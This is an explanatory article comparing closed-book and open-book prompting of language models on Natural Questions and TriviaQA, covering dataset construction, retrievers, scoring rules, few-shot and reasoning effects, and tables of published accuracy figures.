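# Closed-book and open-book prompting of language models on Natural Questions and TriviaQA: how much supplied passages help

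## The two test conditions, the two datasets and the score

Closed-book and open-book prompting are two ways of asking a language model a factual question. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives (the prompt). In the closed-book condition, the prompt contains the question, sometimes preceded by worked examples, but no document. In the open-book condition, the prompt also contains one or more passages, usually from Wikipedia, meant to help with the answer. The gain is the model's open-book accuracy minus its closed-book accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. Much of this work uses two public collections of questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA.

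Training stores many facts in a language model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The facts the model can produce from its weights alone, without a supplied passage, are its parametric knowledge. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues combined a text generator, whose parameters they called the parametric memory, with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called the non-parametric memory. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) applies the same terms to a simpler arrangement, in which the retrieved text goes into the prompt with the question.

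A small gain from supplied passages may mean that the model could already answer the questions without them, that the search returned poor passages, or that the scoring rule rejected correct answers. How to interpret the gain therefore depends on the set-up.

### Where the closed-book test came from

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gave the closed-book test its name. Earlier systems either received a text that contained the answer (reading comprehension) or searched a large collection for one (open-domain question answering), which the paper likened to an open-book exam. In the closed-book test, the model, T5, received only the question and had to answer from what it had learned in training.

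T5 was fine-tuned before it was tested, meaning that it was trained further on each dataset's own questions and answers, so it had seen thousands of examples of the kind of answer that scores well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, skipped this step, relied on prompting alone, and called the result an "even stricter setting". Closed-book scores for fine-tuned and prompted models therefore measure different things, even on identical questions.

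### One question, three prompts

Several research groups have used the NQ query "who got the first nobel prize in physics" in their published sample prompts. The table shows three prompts that ask it. Two are zero-shot, meaning they have no worked examples, and come from *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023). The third is few-shot, meaning it starts with solved questions, usually between 1 and 64 of them. It follows a five-example template for TriviaQA in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), with the Nobel question in the open slot at the end.

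| | Closed-book, zero-shot | Closed-book, few-shot | Open-book, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | none | none | two, titled "Nobel Prize" and "Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine" |
| Worked examples | none | five, such as Bruce Willis's real first name (Walter) and Judi Dench's birthplace (York) | none |
| Instruction | "Answer these questions:" | none | "Based on these texts, answer these questions:" |
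| Question | "Who got the first nobel prize in physics?" | the same | the same |

The worked examples show the model what format to use and contain nothing about physics. All five answers are one word long, so the model is likely to give just a name too. An instruction can convey the same format. In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) used zero-shot prompts to request a very short phrase, and gave "1998" and "James Bond" as examples of the length.

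The text added to an open-book prompt may or may not help. In the lines that Ram and colleagues print from their two passages, one describes a protest by Swedish writers who had expected Tolstoy to win a prize, and the other mentions Alfred Nobel's birth in Stockholm. Neither names the first physics laureate. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked the same question with five documents, making sure that exactly one held the answer, and also with that document alone. An oracle passage is one that researchers choose because they know it contains the answer, which removes search errors from the test.

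The instruction also differs from study to study. Liu and colleagues told the model to answer "using only the provided search results". Under the stricter template in *Parallel Key-Value Cache Fusion for Position Invariant RAG* (2025), the model must reply "Unanswerable" if no document gives a valid answer. Ren and colleagues instead invited the commercial models they tested to use their own knowledge where the passages had no direct answer.

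Suppose a model knows who the first laureate was and receives Ram and colleagues' two passages. If it follows the permissive instruction, it names him and gets the question right. If it follows the strict one, it replies "Unanswerable" and misses a question it would have got right without passages, which lowers the measured gain from supplying them.

### How Natural Questions was made

The questions in NQ are real Google search queries. In *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time, and kept those that looked like questions. They then searched Google for each query and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared in the first five results.

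One of about fifty annotators then looked at the query and the page. The annotator judged whether the question was clear and factual, marked the smallest paragraph, table or list that contained everything needed to answer it (the long answer), and then marked the words inside it that gave the answer (the short answer). Annotators rejected 14% of the queries as bad questions. They found a long answer for 49% of all queries and a short answer, or a plain yes or no, for 36%.

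People marking short answers disagree on where an answer begins and ends. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators to mark the answer to a question about where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, and collected 11 distinct correct answers. Some annotators marked "to the lungs", others marked "the lungs" or "lungs", and a few marked a long phrase about the pulmonary arteries.

The original Natural Questions task gave the system the Wikipedia page. Closed-book and open-book tests use a version often called NQ-open, which comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019). They kept only questions with a short answer, dropped answers of more than five tokens (words or pieces of words), and removed the page. Google keeps the official test questions private, so they used the public development questions as their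 test set. Filtering reduced these from 7,830 to 3,610.

### How TriviaQA was made, and its several test sets

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took the questions and answers in *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then searched for evidence. They entered each question into Bing, excluded trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten pages. They also collected the Wikipedia articles on people, places and things mentioned in the question. They then discarded every document that did not contain the answer, which left 95,956 question-answer pairs with an average of about six documents each. A document can contain the answer's words without answering the question. When a human annotator checked, the evidence was sufficient for about 80% of the Wikipedia questions and 75% of the web ones.

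The two datasets differ in whether the person asking already knew the answer. Natural Questions consists of Google queries, usually typed by people who wanted to find something out. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz writers, who already had the answers and, as Lee and colleagues point out, tend to load their questions with hints. One TriviaQA question, whose answer is Ozcot, asks what the author L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

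Joshi and colleagues released their questions in a Wikipedia set and a web set, grouped by source of evidence, with small human-checked subsets of each. They also released an unfiltered collection of 110,495 question-answer pairs, which includes questions whose evidence failed the filter. Lee and colleagues built their open version of TriviaQA from the unfiltered collection and again used the development questions as the test set.

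| Question set | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, original | 307,373 | 7,830 | 7,842 |
| NQ-open | 79,168 | 8,757 | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 61,888 | 7,993 | 7,701 |
| TriviaQA, web | 76,496 | 9,951 | 9,509 |
| TriviaQA, unfiltered (open version) | 78,785 | 8,837 | 11,313 |

A "TriviaQA score" reported without naming the test set can therefore refer to quite different questions. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system got 56.8% right on the unfiltered test and 68.0% on the Wikipedia test. The Wikipedia questions themselves seem to be easier, even for a model that doesn't search. The set keeps only questions for which a search found a Wikipedia article containing the answer, but the largest T5 model of Roberts and colleagues, which uses no search, also scored higher on it, with 50.1% against 42.3% on the public questions.

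Mixing the sets can badly distort a comparison. On the Wikipedia test, the retrieval system leads T5 by 17.9 points, but the lead shrinks to 6.7 if T5's Wikipedia score is compared with the retrieval system's unfiltered score. These are two different fine-tuned models, so neither figure is a gain in the sense used here, but the same mistake would distort a gain just as much. Comparisons also need care when studies use subsets. Liu and colleagues used the 2,655 NQ-open questions whose long answer is a paragraph, and Ren and colleagues drew samples of 500 questions from each dataset.

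### The retriever and the usual Wikipedia corpus

In most open-book tests a search component, the retriever, picks the passages. It takes a question and a large collection of texts and returns the few that score highest, anywhere from one to a hundred. The older method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval compares meanings, or tries to. In the version that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, introduced under the name DPR, one neural network turns the question *q* into a list of 768 numbers, E_Q(*q*), and a second turns each passage *p* into another such list, E_P(*p*). The score is their dot product:

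sim(*q*, *p*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*p*)

Training raises a question's score with a passage that answers it and lowers its score with other passages, including one that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question of who the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* is. The useful passage uses the word "villain", which a dense retriever can connect with "bad guy" but BM25 cannot.

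Studies nearly always use the same collection of passages. Karpukhin and colleagues built it from the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, information boxes and lists, then cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. Lewis and colleagues, Ram and colleagues and Ren and colleagues all searched passages cut from that 2018 snapshot, and *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) still uses it. Sharing a collection makes studies easier to compare, but removing the tables leaves gaps. In NQ, 19% of the long answers are tables, and a retriever can find the facts in them only if they also appear in running text.

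Even without that handicap, retrievers do not always find the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues measured how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained it. BM25 retrieved such a passage for 59.1% of NQ questions and 66.9% of TriviaQA questions, and DPR did so for 78.4% and 79.4%, which still leaves about one question in five without one. These figures also overstate how often the passages help, because a passage can contain the right string by accident. Lee and colleagues cite a question about the number of districts in Alabama (seven), for which a search may return the sentence that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food.

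*Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) measures a model's parametric knowledge in two ways, by its closed-book accuracy and by the share of questions it answers correctly when none of its five retrieved passages contains the answer. Those correct answers probably came from the model's weights.

### Four ways to score an answer

Exact match (EM) is the traditional score. The scoring program lowercases the model's answer and the reference answer, removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, and gives one point if the two are then identical and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and recall R is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts.

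Answer containment is less strict. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct if any reference answer appeared anywhere in the output. The fourth method uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right, given the question, the reference and the answer.

For the Nobel question NQ lists a single reference, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", as *RetroLLM* (2024) shows. Four possible replies would score as follows, if the grading model does its job:

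| Reply | EM | F1 | Containment | Grading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | right |
| The first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. | 0 | 0.46 | 1 | right |
| Wilhelm Röntgen | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | right |
| Hendrik Lorentz, not Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | wrong |

The verbose second reply has ten words without "the", and three of them match, so P is 0.3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.46. Its exact-match score is 0, the same as for the false reply in the last row.

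Some researchers trim the output before scoring it. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) describes a closed-book TriviaQA test that uses 32 worked examples and counts only the text before the first line break, comma or period. Under that rule, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, a German physicist" would be marked correct, but the verbose sentence would still be marked wrong because the name comes last.

The third reply is directly relevant to open-book tests. One Wikipedia passage quoted in *RetroLLM* calls the laureate "Wilhelm Röntgen", while the list of physics laureates, as quoted in *Just read twice* (2024), includes the middle name. Both passages give the right answer, but a model that copies the name from the first fails exact match, while one that copies it from the second passes if it stops after the name. TriviaQA's scoring is more lenient. Where the answer is the subject of a Wikipedia article,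 as it was for 93% of a sample of 200, Joshi and colleagues also accept the other names that Wikipedia records for it.

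## Tests without passages: how much models answer from memory

Anything that changes the closed-book score also changes the gain from supplied passages. Larger models and better training text raise the closed-book score because they store more facts in the model's weights. Worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule can change the score just as much without adding any facts to the weights. In newer models, the score also depends on whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

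### GPT-3, Gopher and the question sets behind their scores

The best-known early results come from two large models, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion). Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher on 152 tasks, including NQ and TriviaQA, in *Scaling Language Models*. The table gives exact-match scores in percent by the number of worked examples in the prompt. It also includes Chinchilla, a smaller DeepMind model from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

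| Model and question set | 0 examples | 1 | 5 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, NQ | 14.6 | 23.0 | – | 29.9 |
| Gopher, NQ | 10.1 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Chinchilla, NQ | 16.6 | – | 31.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | – | 71.2 |
| Gopher, TriviaQA "unfiltered, test" | 52.8 | – | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Chinchilla, TriviaQA "unfiltered, test" | 67.0 | – | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Gopher, TriviaQA "filtered, dev" | 43.5 | – | 57.0 | 57.2 |
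| Chinchilla, TriviaQA "filtered, dev" | 55.4 | – | 64.1 | 64.6 |

The NQ rows are probably comparable. Rae and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' test questions. The Chinchilla paper labels its NQ questions "dev", which is consistent with using the same set, because Lee and colleagues made their test set from the public development questions. GPT-3's questions may differ slightly. Lee and colleagues dropped answers of more than five tokens, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* prints an NQ question, about who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, with a fourteen-word reference answer.

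The TriviaQA rows are harder to match up because the Chinchilla paper seems to have swapped the labels "filtered" and "unfiltered". It lists GPT-3's 71.2% under "unfiltered, test", but OpenAI's researchers obtained that score from the test server for the Wikipedia questions. It also describes the "filtered" set as the one used in earlier open-book work, although Lee and colleagues built the usual open-book set from the unfiltered collection. The scores also suggest a swap, since Gopher does better on the set labelled "unfiltered", just as T5 did better on the Wikipedia questions. If the labels are swapped, GPT-3's 71.2% should be compared with Gopher's 61.3%, which gives GPT-3 a lead of about 10 points. Rae and colleagues' own table compares it with 57.2%, a lead of 14 points.

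### Model size and training text

Rae and colleagues also trained five smaller versions of Gopher on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens, so size is the main difference between the models. The scores below again measure exact match. The largest model's zero-shot TriviaQA score comes from the Chinchilla paper.

| Parameters | NQ, 0 examples | NQ, 64 | TriviaQA, 0 examples | TriviaQA, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
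| 44 million | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 117 million | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| 417 million | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.4 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 billion | 6.1 | 16.5 | 19.9 | 36.1 |
| 280 billion | 10.1 | 28.2 | 43.5 | 57.2 |

Scores rise with each increase in model size, and Rae and colleagues take this as a sign that models use some of their capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 shows the same pattern. With 64 examples, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 21.0% on NQ and 57.5% on TriviaQA, while the full model scored 29.9% and 71.2%.

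Training text matters as well. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on four times as much text, and it beats Gopher on both datasets at every number of examples tested for both models. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model also beats Gopher on TriviaQA's "filtered" development questions, scoring 64.0% with 64 examples according to *LLaMA* (2023). The mix of text may also matter. Rae and colleagues suspected that Gopher trailed GPT-3 on NQ because GPT-3 was trained on 50% more examples from Wikipedia, but they did not test this.

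### Why worked examples help when they contain no relevant facts

Adding 64 worked examples to the prompt raises Gopher's NQ score from 10.1% to 28.2%. The examples rarely contain the fact that the new question asks for, but they show the expected length and form of an answer, and the exact-match score depends heavily on both.

The pattern of improvement supports this explanation. The first example adds 10.0 points, the next four add 4.4, and the remaining 59 add only 3.7. A model can pick up a format from one or two examples, whereas more examples would presumably keep supplying more useful facts. On one of the two TriviaQA sets, Gopher does slightly worse with 64 examples than with five. The smallest model in Gopher's family gains almost nothing on NQ, because it can copy the format but has few facts to answer with.

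Even with examples in the prompt, Gopher often added extra information to its answers. Rae and colleagues trimmed its output, keeping only the text before a comma, final full stop or line break, but still found many correct answers that had been marked wrong. For example, when asked how long one full precession of the Earth's axis takes, Gopher answered "25,700 years", but the reference answers were "26,000 years" and "approximately 26,000 years".

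Human grading gives a better idea of how much exact match misses. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) reports results from grading answers to part of NQ-open by hand. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored nearly 60 points higher under human grading than under exact match in the zero-shot condition. Across all the models studied, more than half of the string-matching failures were answers that meant the same as a reference answer.

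The problem persists with newer models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, using zero-shot prompts. It scored 6.0% on NQ by exact match. Ma and Hewitt then had a second model extract the single answer from each reply and checked whether that answer contained any of the reference answers. On this measure, which they call extracted recall, the same replies scored 30.7%. The corresponding TriviaQA scores were 36.5% and 60.1%.

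A zero-shot closed-book score under exact match understates what the model has stored, sometimes severely. This can inflate the measured gain from passages, because a passage often contains the answer in a short form that the model can copy. Some of the improvement may come from better-formatted answers.

Few-shot examples probably do more than show the model what format to answer in. In Kamalloo and Dziri's human grading, zero-shot InstructGPT matched the best existing systems and few-shot InstructGPT beat them, so the examples still seem to have helped when wording no longer mattered. OpenAI's researchers suggested that NQ's questions differ from the text GPT-3 learned from, and that examples help the model adapt. But part of the few-shot advantage could also come from clearer answers, which are easier for people to grade.

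### Why TriviaQA scores are so much higher than NQ scores

With 64 examples, GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA and 29.9% on NQ. One established reason for the gap is TriviaQA's more lenient scoring. For a TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists accepted answers that include "Duchamp", "Marcel du Champ", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp" and "R.Mutt", a name Duchamp used to sign a work. For the NQ question about Tess, the same paper prints only the fourteen-word reference, so a model that answered "Della Reese" would fail exact match against it.

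*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives both string-matching and human scores for the same models on both datasets, so readers can estimate how much such differences matter. The table shows the three models without a search component.

| Model | NQ, string matching | NQ, human | TriviaQA, string matching | TriviaQA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9 | 63.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
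| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 86.8 |

Scored by string matching, each model does about 20 points better on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. Human grading cuts the gap to 2.3 points for GPT-3.5, 6.5 for GPT-4 and 13.7 for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The scoring method therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, though the share varies by model.

The explanations for the rest are less certain:

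- **Wording.** The hints in quiz questions may give the model more to connect with an answer. To test this properly, someone would have to ask for the same facts with and without the hints.
- **Fame of the subjects.** OpenAI's researchers thought that NQ asks for "very fine-grained knowledge on Wikipedia" and might be testing the limits of GPT-3's capacity. There is good evidence that fame helps recall in general. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked at facts that Google's Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce when shown the surrounding Wikipedia text. Without that text, the model recalled 84.6% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. But their questions came from neither NQ nor TriviaQA, so this does not show that TriviaQA's subjects are more famous.
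- **Leaked answers.** *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3 had seen most of TriviaQA's test questions and answers online during training. Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gap. DeepMind removed documents that overlapped heavily with test sets from Gopher's training text, and Gopher still scored about twice as high on TriviaQA as on NQ.

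### Closed-book scores in 2026

Newer models often write out intermediate text, called reasoning or thinking, before answering. It is easy to see why this helps with mathematics, but less obvious why it should help with a question such as who wrote a certain book, where there is nothing to work out.

Models can score higher without supplied passages if they first write out relevant text themselves. In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering* (2022), a model wrote background text for each question, then answered with that text in the prompt. Combining answers over several texts raised closed-book TriviaQA accuracy from 55.3% to 68.6%, about level with the 68.0% of open-book methods. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) uses five worked examples that each give a passage before the answer, so that the model recites a passage from memory before answering. With 20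 recitations per question, TriviaQA scores rose from 48.7% to 53.4% for one model and from 45.9% to 49.0% for another.

Ma and Hewitt tested four models trained to reason. Their prompt contained only the question and an instruction to put the final answer between tags. For three of the models, they also forced the reasoning section to stay empty. They measured performance by extracted recall.

| Model | TriviaQA, no reasoning | TriviaQA, reasoning | NQ, no reasoning | NQ, reasoning |
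|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | – | 90.8 | – | 57.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

GPT-5.2 answered 90.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, so passages could add at most 9.2 points. Its 57.0% on NQ appears to leave much more room for improvement, but that score is not a reliable measure of what it knows. Human graders had already given GPT-4 80.3% on NQ in 2023, so at least part of GPT-5.2's shortfall probably comes from NQ's reference answers.

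Reasoning added about 15 points on TriviaQA for GPT-OSS-20B and 14 for Olmo, but less than one for the smallest model. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, since a model trained to reason has probably had little practice answering after an empty reasoning section. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores by a further 0.8 points on average across the four models and two datasets. On mathematics problems, the same phrase slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models. Ma and Hewitt conclude that training taught the models to reason well about mathematics but not about their own stored facts.

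To see whether training could improve this, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. GPT-OSS-20B received 1 point for an exact match on a TriviaQA training question and 0.5 if its answer merely contained the reference answer, with a small penalty for leaving out the tags. They did not score the reasoning.

| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA, exact match | TriviaQA, extracted recall | NQ, exact match | NQ, extracted recall |
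|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 60.1 | 6.0 | 30.7 |
| After training | 63.6 | 70.0 | 18.2 | 34.9 |

Exact match on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, but extracted recall rose by only 9.9, so much of the improvement in exact match came from more concise answers, which the reward encouraged. The 4.2-point rise in extracted recall on NQ, which was not used in training, is stronger evidence that the model improved at recalling facts. Training on TriviaQA answers without any real reasoning instead reduced recall on TriviaQA to at most 26.3%, far below its starting level.

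The reasoning did not visibly improve, though. On TriviaQA its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and some successes look more like better first guesses. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid". After training, its first guess was the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling.

### Missing facts and facts the model fails to recall

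If reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one with no document supplied, some closed-book failures must involve facts that the model has stored but cannot reach. Calderon and colleagues tried to measure how many. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, tested 13 models, and collected eight answers to every question. A question's grade is the share of its clearly right or wrong answers that are right:

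g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

They counted a fact as encoded if the model scored above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that included the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, and as known only if the model scored above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions about the fact. Two of these questions asked for one half of the fact (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two for the other half (which band first played at the Boardwalk club?).

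The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. For models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with 5–20% of those that were not encoded.

The definitions exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The surrounding text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that the text would not reveal. Even so, the difference in recovery rates is hard to explain unless reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already encoded. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts, supports this explanation and concludes that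 reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge.

Model size seems to affect how many facts a model stores more than how well it recalls them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion one. As size increased, a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had encoded but could not recall. When a small model gets a closed-book question wrong, it therefore usually lacks the fact, whereas a large model may well have encoded the fact but failed to recall it from that prompt.

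### How reasoning brings facts out

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated the mechanism by which reasoning affects factual recall. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B because reasoning can be switched on or off in these models, which are trained to work in both modes. They tested each model both ways on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They did not test NQ or TriviaQA.

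They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because the model without reasoning would eventually find the same answers. Instead the advantage persisted and often widened. To sum it up in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of k, with more weight on the larger ones:

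Ω = Σ k · [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k, for k from 1 to 100

Ω was highest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled that model's pass@k at some values of k. Reasoning helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement.

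One way reasoning can improve recall is by giving the model extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-answer accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Real reasoning gave 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so the meaningless text produced most of the gain for a single answer. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that length matters and not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

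With many samples per question, real reasoning did clearly better than filler, so its content must matter too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. With reasoning switched off and the remaining facts in the prompt, the model did considerably better than with filler of the same length. In one case, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list that included the first nine.

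This result complicates closed-book testing, because a model that reasons before answering in effect writes itself a short passage from memory. A retrieved passage then has fewer wrong answers to correct. If the gain from retrieved passages is measured with reasoning off, it may largely reflect facts that the model could have recalled by itself.

The passages a model writes from memory can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the answers were right when all the facts were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Hard questions probably exaggerate the difference because they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping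 only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, though these higher figures are not strictly closed-book because the selection relies on web search.

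## Same-model comparisons with retrieved passages

The effect of supplied passages is easier to isolate when a single frozen model, one that receives no further training, answers the same questions with and without them. If the closed-book and open-book scores come from different models, the gap between the scores also reflects differences in size, training text and fine-tuning.

Ram and colleagues ran this test on three sizes of LLaMA, and Ren and colleagues ran it on five models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2. Neither group included worked examples in the prompt. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, gave Gopher 15 worked examples, and *REPLUG* (2023) reports results for OpenAI's Codex with 16. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, tested LLaMA 65B both without examples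 and with five. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Study | Model | Examples | Retriever | Passages | NQ, closed → open | TriviaQA, closed → open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ram and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 0 | DPR | 2 | 10.3 → 28.0 | 47.5 → 56.0 |
| | LLaMA 13B | 0 | DPR | 2 | 12.0 → 31.0 | 54.8 → 60.1 |
| | LLaMA 33B | 0 | DPR | 2 | 13.7 → 32.3 | 58.3 → 62.7 |
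| Lazaridou and colleagues | Gopher 280B, 1 answer | 15 | Google | 1 | 21.7 → 23.1 | – |
| | Gopher 280B, best of 200 | 15 | Google | 50, separate | 25.8 → 32.7 | – |
| *REPLUG* | Codex | 16 | Contriever (dense) | 10, separate | 40.6 → 44.7 | 73.6 → 76.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | LLaMA 65B | 0 | DRAGON+ (dense) | several, separate | 5.2 → 28.8 | 55.8 → 72.6 |
| | LLaMA 65B | 5 | DRAGON+ (dense) | several, separate | 31.6 → 42.3 | 71.8 → 74.9 |
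| Ren and colleagues | LLaMA2 | 0 | RocketQAv2 (dense) | 10 | 16.6 → 33.4 | 48.8 → 58.6 |
| | GPT-4 | 0 | RocketQAv2 (dense) | 10 | 34.6 → 43.6 | 75.8 → 69.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0 | BGE-large (dense) | 5 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 54.1 → 55.5 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 0 | BGE-large (dense) | 5 | 34.8 → 34.6 | 68.2 → 61.6 |

The scores are exact-match percentages, except in the Qwen3 rows, where an answer counts if it equals or contains a reference answer. "Separate" means each passage went into its own prompt and the researchers combined the results afterwards. For Codex and LLaMA 65B, they averaged the model's output probabilities, giving more weight to passages the retriever scored highly. Using separate prompts seems to make little difference. *REPLUG* cites an earlier test in which Codex read ten passages in one prompt and scored 44.2% on NQ and 76.0% on TriviaQA, within a point of its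 scores in the table.

In every study that covers both datasets, retrieved passages help the model more on NQ than on TriviaQA, or hurt it less. The size of the effect varies widely, from a gain of 23.6 points to a slight loss on NQ, and from a gain of 16.8 points to a loss of 6.8 on TriviaQA.

### Points, ratios and errors removed

How large a gain looks also depends on the arithmetic. If *c* is the closed-book score and *o* the open-book score, both in percent, there are three common ways to compare them:

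- the gain in points, *o* − *c*
- the ratio, *o* / *c*
- the share of closed-book errors removed, (*o* − *c*) / (100 − *c*)

With retrieved passages, LLaMA 13B's score on NQ rose from 12.0% to 31.0%. This 19.0-point gain brought it to 2.6 times its closed-book score and cut its error rate by 22%. On TriviaQA, its score rose from 54.8% to 60.1%, a 5.3-point gain that brought it to 1.1 times its closed-book score and cut its error rate by 12%. The gain in points was more than three times as large on NQ as on TriviaQA, but the percentage reduction in errors was a little less than twice as large, because the model made fewer closed-book errors on TriviaQA.

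The measures can also disagree about whether larger models gain less:

| Model | NQ, points | NQ, ratio | NQ, errors removed | TriviaQA, points | TriviaQA, ratio | TriviaQA, errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17.7 | 2.7 | 20% | 8.5 | 1.18 | 16% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 22% | 5.3 | 1.10 | 12% |
| LLaMA 33B | 18.6 | 2.4 | 22% | 4.4 | 1.08 | 11% |

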